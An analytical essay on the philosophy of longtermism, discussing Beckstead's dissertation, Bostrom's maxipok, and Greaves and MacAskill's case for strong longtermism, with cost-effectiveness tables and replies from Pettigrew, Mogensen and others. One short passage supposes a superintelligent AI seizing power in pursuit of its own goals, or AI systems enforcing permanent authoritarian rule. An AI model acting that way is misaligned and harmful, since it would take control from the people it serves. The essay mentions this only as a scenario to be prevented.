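Beckstead uses the world's *trajectory* to mean a rough summary of how things develop over time, which he suggests picturing as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on. Curing a child's blindness has the *proximate benefit* that the child can see. It also has ripple effects. The child becomes a more productive adult and the parents have more free time, which may make the economy grow slightly faster. Faster growth of this kind is an example of *speeding up development*, which means moving along the same graphs sooner, whereas a *trajectory change* alters the graphs themselves.

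Thomas Edison probably only sped up development, because someone else would soon have invented the light bulb. The framers of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, since they could easily have written a different document and the one they wrote is now hard to amend. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change in Beckstead's sense, though some later writers use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the EA Forum, limits it to improvements that don't come from preventing existential catastrophe.

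Beckstead agrees with Bostrom that safety matters more than speed in itself, but speed might also affect safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war causes extinction. The combined risk is one in a million. Getting through this period in 99 years would reduce that risk by a hundredth of its size, or one in 100 million. On Beckstead's figures, this reduction adds 100 expected years.

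He accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead, and says only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out. Ord's example of an invention that destroys humanity shows how the result could be negative.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

On page 11, Beckstead applies this reasoning to saving lives. Richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. It "now seems more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He repeats the point about ripple effects more cautiously on page 72.

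The passage is about consequences for the far future. Beckstead says that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving either of the two lives is about equally important. "Other things being equal" also sets aside cost, although a donor can usually save many more lives for the same money in a poor country.

Even with these qualifications, the conclusion is poorly supported. Productivity and innovation affect the far future mainly by speeding up development, which Beckstead himself says might make extinction either more or less likely. If it makes extinction more likely, the larger ripple effects count against saving the life in the rich country.

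Critics have also attacked Beckstead's work on moral grounds, and at least one has called him a white supremacist. A participant in the online discussion *Is existential risk a useless category?* rejected that label as resting on "extremely shaky argumentation". The passage on page 11 is about economic productivity and does not mention race, but acting on it would favour people who are already better off.

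### Why maxipok does not follow

Beckstead argues that maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, doesn't follow from his assumptions, even if they show that preventing extinction is better than providing proximate benefits or speeding up development. There are also smaller trajectory changes to consider. A lasting improvement in values or institutions that made the whole future one millionth better would be worth as much as a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of losing it. Preventing a catastrophe would achieve more, but the smaller change might be much easier.

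A change to the long-term trajectory would have to last, but future people can usually fix the problems they inherit. Beckstead gives two exceptions. If values change, people may no longer consider the problem a problem, and if a bad standard becomes entrenched, replacing it may take more effort than it is worth. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because so many people have learned it. QWERTY has lasted about a century and a half, which is very short compared with the periods in his argument.

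Beckstead thinks the best ways of producing small trajectory changes may be indirect, such as improving education or political systems, because most such changes are unpredictable. For example, no one could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

Bostrom pointed out in a 2013 reply that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best". He thought the concept of existential risk was useful if most likely futures are either very good or very bad. Extinction fits that pattern, and he suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time, in which case a slightly worse start would make little difference in the end.

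MacAskill took Beckstead's side of the dispute in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025, and then with Assadi in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). MacAskill and Assadi separate an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% worse at every later time by limiting diversity and freedom. If a future without that government is worth 100 if humanity survives, creating the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, even though it is the right choice under maxipok.

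Because one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, much depends on whether Bostrom is right that futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that civilizations would converge on the best course. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up space and use it very differently, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

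Bostrom's pattern might also hold if there were an upper limit on value that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi object that there is probably no matching limit on how bad things can get. Even a tiny chance of a future full of suffering could then outweigh the limited good and give human survival negative expected value.

They also argue that changes short of catastrophe could last. Advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them. They think a permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely as extinction this century.

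A commenter replying online to MacAskill and Assadi defended maxipok by arguing that most such changes with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. These changes would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. The commenter admits exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not. The commenter's claim may be a reasonable guess about which changes last, but Bostrom's astronomical waste argument provides no evidence for it. Beckstead is therefore right that Bostrom's argument alone does not establish maxipok.

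### People who might never exist

Strict person-affecting views would undermine Additionality. Beckstead describes these views as dividing people into those whose interests count fully and "extra" people, whose interests count for less or not at all. The extra people might be, for example, everyone not yet alive or everyone whose existence depends on our choice.

Beckstead thinks the argument that never existing is worse for nobody has an implausible consequence. By the same reasoning, never existing is better for nobody, so it would not be bad for a child to be born to a life of nothing but suffering.

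Many defenders therefore count the misery of extra people but not their happiness. Beckstead replies with the case of a mother who has two options. The first gives her child a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. The second guarantees a life that is neither good nor bad. The first seems much better, but if only the possible misery counts, she should choose the second.

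*Moderate* views give the happiness of extra people some weight. At 5%, the mother should accept a small enough risk, but not a 95% chance of a life worth 100 and a 5% chance of one worth −100. The value of that gamble would be

0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25.

A much higher weight avoids this result, but then the view differs little from one that counts everyone equally.

Beckstead's own view seems to imply that a philanthropist would do more good by paying couples to have ten extra children than by restoring the sight of ten blind people, because the children would gain sight and everything else in a good life. Beckstead admits this is hard to accept, but finds it less troubling than the implications of person-affecting views, especially about extinction.

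Beckstead adds that the far future would still be very important if extra people counted for only 1% as much as others. On his figures, though, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which gains 10,000 years, would then be worth 100 ordinary years, the same as doubling the value of this century. Larger reductions would still be worth more.

A later version of the argument, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, avoids the question of whether creating people is good, which Beckstead describes as running the argument with "one less premise". If humanity survives, the importance of giving it a good trajectory grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who will live. This version supports improving the future more directly than it supports preventing extinction. It may not persuade people who give no moral weight to anyone whose existence depends on our choices,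 because large changes to history alter who is born.

### Does each extra century matter less?

Period Independence would fail if good centuries had diminishing value. Additional periods matter less and less on both a *capped model* and a *diminishing value model*, but only the capped model puts an upper limit on their total value.

In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Beckstead tests these models with two cases. In the first, humanity has lived on Earth for a billion years and the Sun is about to end all life there, but people could settle one more planet for another billion years. Settling it seems extremely important, yet a low enough cap would make it almost worthless. In the second, humanity has already lived across much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years and could settle one last planet for another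 billion.

The two planets are equally valuable under Period Independence, but diminishing value models make the second less valuable. Beckstead admits that this lower valuation is intuitively attractive, but he attributes its appeal to a known bias. In one experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving the same number in a camp of 250,000, as if the proportion saved mattered.

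The comparison is not decisive, because nearly everyone agrees that the size of the camp is irrelevant, while the two sides dispute the importance of past lives. Beckstead also relies on intuition in Our Surprising History. He argues in his defence that moral intuitions are often unreliable and inconsistent, so we should compare theories across many cases rather than reject one over a few bad results.

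A cap on the value of future generations would weaken Beckstead's conclusion only if humanity came close to it fairly soon. If humanity neared the cap after 100 million years, later generations would add little value, but if reaching it took hundreds of trillions of years, the cap might barely affect his conclusion. Larry Temkin, who supervised the dissertation, developed a capped model for other moral ideals but rejects using it to limit the value of future generations.

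### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

Without a cap, Risk Neutrality creates its own problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate it with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and almost certainly dies that night.

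Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for evaluating such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure reward for an arbitrarily small chance of some vastly larger one. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

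The proof uses the devil's method, starting with any certain reward. If the theory is not timid, some larger reward always makes up for a slight reduction in probability, so enough trades will bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

Period Independence puts no limit on how good the future can be, so together with Risk Neutrality it makes Beckstead's argument reckless. In the dissertation he shows that recklessness leads to *fanaticism*, meaning a preference for any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, over any finite good. If a tiny chance of some huge finite good is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite good is better still. The value of a housing programme would then depend almost entirely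 on whether it made some infinite good slightly more likely. Other philosophers use "fanaticism" more broadly, for letting a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh any sure but modest one, which is nearly what Beckstead calls recklessness.

Timid theories avoid this, but they can make the best choice depend on how well life has gone in distant places we cannot affect, as in Our Surprising History. Beckstead and Thomas argue that uncertainty about which theory is right doesn't remove the problem either, because if we handle moral uncertainty by the usual methods of expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes us reckless too.

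Beckstead has no solution, but he recommends using reckless reasoning where its results seem plausible and timid reasoning elsewhere. In practice, this means accepting the case for shaping the far future while generally ignoring far-fetched infinite rewards. He defends this approach only as the best one until someone finds a better one. It leaves unclear how small a probability has to be before we should ignore it. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk may seem large enough for humanity to take seriously, but if a million people contributed equally, each person's share would be one in a trillion.

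## How Greaves and MacAskill rebuild the argument

Beckstead claimed that shaping the far future is "what matters most", but he didn't say how much better a far-future project has to be, so the claim is hard to test. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, replaced it with a comparison of gains and losses. They credit Bostrom with an argument from total utilitarianism and Beckstead with one from somewhat broader assumptions. They describe their own case as more rigorous and compatible with a much wider range of views, and they add a new argument about duty.

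Greaves and MacAskill narrowed their thesis over time. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), they claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations", the best option is one of the few with the best effects on the very long run. Their 2021 revision, under the same title, covers only the most important decisions people face today. These include how a society or a philanthropist spends money that could go to any cause, and how someone chooses a career. The published version, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad), keeps the 2021 definition of strong longtermism.

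### The benefit ratio

*Axiological strong longtermism* is a thesis about which options are better. In the 2021 paper it has two clauses, both about the most important decisions of today:

1. Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
2. Any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now. They measure benefits by how much better we can expect the outcome to be, at the time we decide, than if the money were wasted.

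Greaves and MacAskill derive both clauses from a condition they call the *benefit ratio*. It holds if the most good we can expect to do in the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the most good we can expect to do in the near future.

Suppose the best we can do for the near future is worth 1, and the best we can harmlessly do for the far future is worth 100. An option within 10% of the best overall is then worth at least 90. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 89 comes from the far future, which satisfies the second clause. If we exclude options that harm people now, the first clause also follows, because 89 is close to the maximum of 100. Without that exclusion, a project that did 1,000 units of good in the far future and 900 units of harm in the near future would also be worth 100 overall. The harmless option would be among the best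 overall but far from the best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill consider the exclusion innocuous for their purposes.

### Lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term example, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They count only the short-term benefits of bednets, and accept that a more speculative project might do better.

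Greaves and MacAskill need to estimate the expected number of future beings, and the largest scenarios dominate any such estimate. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32 lives to the estimate. Their main figure is 10^24, which they think is too low. For readers who distrust very large scenarios, they also use 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest figure corresponds to a million years on Earth with 10 billion lives per century, and gives no weight to space settlement or conscious computers.

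The table gives the 2021 paper's estimates of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| Spending | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

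In the pandemic row, Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction this century by 1%. Published estimates of that risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The billion therefore reduces the risk by

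0.1% × 1% = 1 in 100,000.

A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion (10^−12). Multiplying by 10^14 future beings gives 100 lives.

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety and the completed asteroid survey beat bednets. The survey does so by a factor of two, which falls short of "many times", and it can't be funded again. Greaves and MacAskill's claim that the benefit ratio holds even on this estimate therefore depends entirely on AI, where they concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence". Their 0.1% figure for existential risk from AI has some support, since a survey of 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5%, but the effect of the $1 billion is their own guess.

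Even on the lowest estimate, the guess would have to be 4,000 times too high for AI safety to do only as well as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also try 10^14 future beings with both AI figures cut to 0.001%, which gives 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets save. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. Thorstad's constant risk is a more serious problem for their argument. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction and held 10 billion lives, Greaves and MacAskill's original AI figures would give about 0.04 future lives per $100.

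Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no current project does more good than bednets, society could pay for research into better projects, or invest the money until one appears. Even a 90% chance that some future government misuses such a fund within a century is a risk of only about 2% a year, and they expect investment returns to exceed that. A critic would therefore have to show that nothing worth funding exists now and that nothing is likely to turn up later.

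### Persistent states

All these figures depend on the assumption that what we do this century still matters long afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill call the opposing view the washing-out hypothesis: the expected effects of our actions fade so quickly that their near-term effects matter most. They agree that this is true of some decisions.

Greaves and MacAskill's reply relies on *persistent states*, which are states of the world that are expected to last an extremely long time once entered. (They called these "attractor states" in the 2019 draft.) If the world might soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, and we can change the odds, then the effect of our action lasts as long as the state does. Extinction is the obvious example of a persistent state. Humanity's continued existence is meant to be another, although it would not be one on Thorstad's assumptions.

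Some examples in which civilization continues involve AI. A superintelligent system might seize power in pursuit of its own goals. Or an authoritarian country that developed superintelligence first might conquer the world, use AI police and soldiers to prevent rebellion, and eventually hand control to a system built to share its leader's goals. Such a system would not age and could copy itself indefinitely.

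These cases are meant to make the argument work without assuming that extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives. If a vast population will exist whatever we do, we can improve its members' lives without settling whether it is good to create happy people. The argument also works for someone who expects the future to be bad on balance, because making it less bad is still worthwhile.

But the argument then covers fewer catastrophes. If AI kills everyone and its successors are not conscious, the loss is again that future people never exist. The estimate of 10^14 excludes digital minds, so on that estimate a person-affecting theorist can count only scenarios in which large numbers of humans live on under bad rule. If those made up a tenth of the catastrophes and were just as bad, the figure would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 10. That is still 400 times the figure for bednets, but the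 one-tenth share is another guess.

Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, says the claim at issue concerns raising the average well-being of a future population of roughly fixed size. Mogensen objects that even if this makes the future better, it may not follow that we ought to do it. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, appeals to Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would change who is born, so if we failed to prevent it, the people living under it could not complain that our inaction had made them worse off, provided their lives were worth living.

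Greaves and MacAskill set aside "narrow" person-affecting views, on which we cannot rank two futures that contain different people. They think "wide" views, which compare levels of well-being whoever the people are, will mostly lead to their conclusion. This is a reasonable answer about which future is better, but Mogensen's objection is about what we have a duty to do.

### Risk aversion and extinction

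Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case, because the projects they recommend reduce the risk of catastrophe, much as insurance does. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that risk aversion can instead favour ending humanity.

Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless human extinction, and the Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future. The last two columns show how a donation changes the chance of each future, in units of one in 10 billion.

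| Future | Value | Present chance | Quiet End | Happy Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | −2 | +3 |
| Middling | 10^13 | over 99.8% | −2 | +2 |
| Extinct within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | +6 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −2 | +1 |

The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value, because it adds three units of probability to the best future and only one to the worst. Pettigrew thinks expected value is the wrong rule and prefers a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a risk-averse person give extra weight to worse outcomes. One version raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to a power such as 1.5. A birdwatcher with this attitude would accept a guaranteed 35 or so new species instead of an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

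This greatly reduces the weight of small chances of very good outcomes. The fund's three extra units of chance for the best future count as only 0.0045, while its one extra unit for the worst future counts as 1.5. Donating to the fund is now worse than doing nothing, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing. On these numbers, much milder risk aversion, with a power of about 1.08, gives the same ranking.

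The two sides disagree about the worst case. Insurance against extinction looks prudent if extinction is the worst that can happen, but not if a long miserable future is possible and far worse. Pettigrew also assumes that working for a happy future makes a miserable one more likely. He points out that safety researchers who imagine the worst uses of a technology may give bad actors a blueprint. But Greaves and MacAskill's AI projects are meant to make permanent misery less likely. If the fund had cut the chance of the worst future by one unit, it would be better than doing nothing, but the Quiet End Foundation would still be better than the fund because it would cut that chance by two.

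Pettigrew then argues that even people who are not risk-averse should accept the conclusion, because a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. For example, if three of eight climbers roped together would rather turn back than risk serious injury, their leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that we need not consider other people's attitudes to risk, and that the Non-Identity Problem undermines doing so for future people. In the published version of his paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew remains agnostic about what we should conclude. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject his decision theory or the total hedonistic utilitarianism he combines it with. The result still refutes the idea that risk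 aversion straightforwardly helps longtermism.

### Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

Another worry is that we have no idea what our actions will do to the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that unforeseeable effects, such as changing who is born centuries from now, plausibly cancel out in expectation. Work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say that the work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

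Greaves and MacAskill also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. We are probably missing something just as important. They respond by including "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility and then acting on our best estimates. This is sensible advice, but it gives no assurance that the estimates are any good.

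On tiny probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill note that people wear seat belts to avoid risks of about one in a million, and that $1 billion for AI safety is supposed to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. But at the same rate, an individual's $10,000 donation reduces the risk by only one in ten billion. They regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but they tentatively accept expected value because the known alternatives also have unattractive implications.

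### From better to ought

*Deontic strong longtermism* says that in the most important decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. This doesn't follow from the axiological thesis unless we must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill bridge the gap with what they call the *stakes-sensitivity argument*:

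1. We ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and our personal reasons for doing otherwise are comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions of today meet these conditions.
3. Therefore, in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the first premise mainly with war. In wartime, people may lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid danger. The premise still allows some absolute prohibitions, perhaps including one on torture. They also deny that their view would justify atrocities, arguing that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

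Mogensen attacks a broader Stakes Principle, according to which high stakes make moral constraints and personal freedoms insignificant, so that we ought to do whatever is best. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 premise is more modest, but they still assume that an enormous total creates a strong duty, whatever the total is made of.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, disputes that strong longtermism is compatible with a wide range of plausible moral views, because some of them reject adding up small benefits to many individuals. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on bednets saves 250,000 people, while the same amount spent on AI safety improves each future person's chances by at most one in 100,000. Someone who compares individual claims one at a time will choose the bednets, however many future people there are.

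Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Fighting would bring only a tiny benefit to any one other person, yet the Briton may well have a duty to fight. They weaken this reply considerably by acknowledging in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that the choice between the near and far future may be relevantly different.

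Greaves and MacAskill answer the non-identity objection by pointing to climate change. Climate policy also changes who is born, and most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet alive, but governments clearly ought to act. This is good evidence that we have some duties to people whose identities depend on what we do, but it does not establish that those duties outweigh our duty to save people who are alive now.

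### How far the argument extends

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, another chapter in the 2025 collection, Greaves and Tarsney consider how much accepting both theses would change. They distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one. The minimal view concerns a few risks and decisions, and the value of spending a little more on them now. On the expansive view, there are many ways to improve the far future, they determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, and this would remain true after large further investments. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

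Greaves and MacAskill had already acknowledged part of this gap. They say they "aren't sure" strong longtermism would still be true if the world spent 10% of its economic output on the best far-future projects, and claim only that present spending is far below the ideal. Returns can fall quickly as spending grows. By their estimates, the completed asteroid survey did about 1,700 times as much good per dollar as finding the remaining large asteroids would. If returns on AI safety fell as steeply, the lowest estimate of 100 lives per $100 would drop to about 0.06 lives, a little over twice the figure for bednets.
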